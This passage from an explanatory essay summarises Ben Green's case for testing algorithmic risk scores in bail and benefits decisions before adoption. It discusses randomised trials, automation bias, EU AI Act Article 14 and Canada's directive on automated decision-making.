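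The person scored can catch mistakes that no reviewer would notice. To do this, they need to see the inputs before the decision, have enough time to dispute them, and have access to somebody who can recalculate the score. A hearing also lets them mention facts that the formula leaves out, such as a recent stroke. Challenging a score will do less to reduce a judge's fear of blame, because she faces the same consequences if the defendant reoffends, even if he has proved that his score should be "medium".

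People can have a right to respond that they cannot use in practice, as happened in Michigan. MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, then treated silence as grounds for penalties. Green makes a similar point about laws that let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Many people do not know about the right or lack the means to use it, and they may lose wages or benefits while they wait. Giving everybody the inputs before the decision would solve part of this problem. Researchers do not seem to have tested this in a controlled trial. Courts could do so fairly easily by sending the scoring sheet to a random half of defence lawyers a day early and counting how many errors each group found.

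### Testing before adoption

A randomised trial can show whether officials decide better with a score than without one. It measures the combined effect of all the mechanisms at work, so researchers don't need to identify each one. Green proposes running smaller tests first. Lay people would try the instrument on past cases, which is quick and cheap and might reveal obvious problems. Judges or caseworkers would then do the same, and the agency would adopt the instrument only if the tests suggested that it would improve their decisions. Researchers could also plant errors in these practice cases and count how many the officials caught, without putting a real defendant at risk.

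A trial with real cases has to be large. If 22% of defendants are released and then arrested again, a court would need roughly 27,000 people in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Dane County's interim data covered fewer than 2,000 people in all, so finding no clear change there does not rule out a modest benefit or harm. Small counties could pool their cases. If enough judges took part, some could see every score and others none, which would avoid having judges ignore scores because they see them only half the time.

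The result would not hold forever, because officials change how they use a score, as Kentucky's judges did. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring overrides after they adopt a score. He would also require them to publish their evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body before they use it. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. This would make agency leaders accountable for the tool they choose, although a council could still approve a bad one.

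### What the EU and Canada require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

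These duties, which are due to apply to risk scores from December 2027, go further than laws under which it only matters whether a person was involved. But awareness is a weak remedy for a bias that has persisted in experiments despite training and explicit instructions, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a second person to check a risk score.

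The 2021 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Green quotes, required federal agencies to assess a system's impact in advance. Where the likely impact was high or very high, it also required "specific human intervention points" and a final human decision. The government has since revised the directive.

High stakes are a good reason for care, but they do not make people better at spotting wrong scores. Green would base an algorithm's role on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would rely mostly on the algorithm if the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed open and rigorous tests. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In the remaining cases, he would have people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves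 their decisions. Bail needs a lot of discretion, so under his approach Dane County would have had to show that its judges decided better with the PSA before using it, and the trial did not show that.
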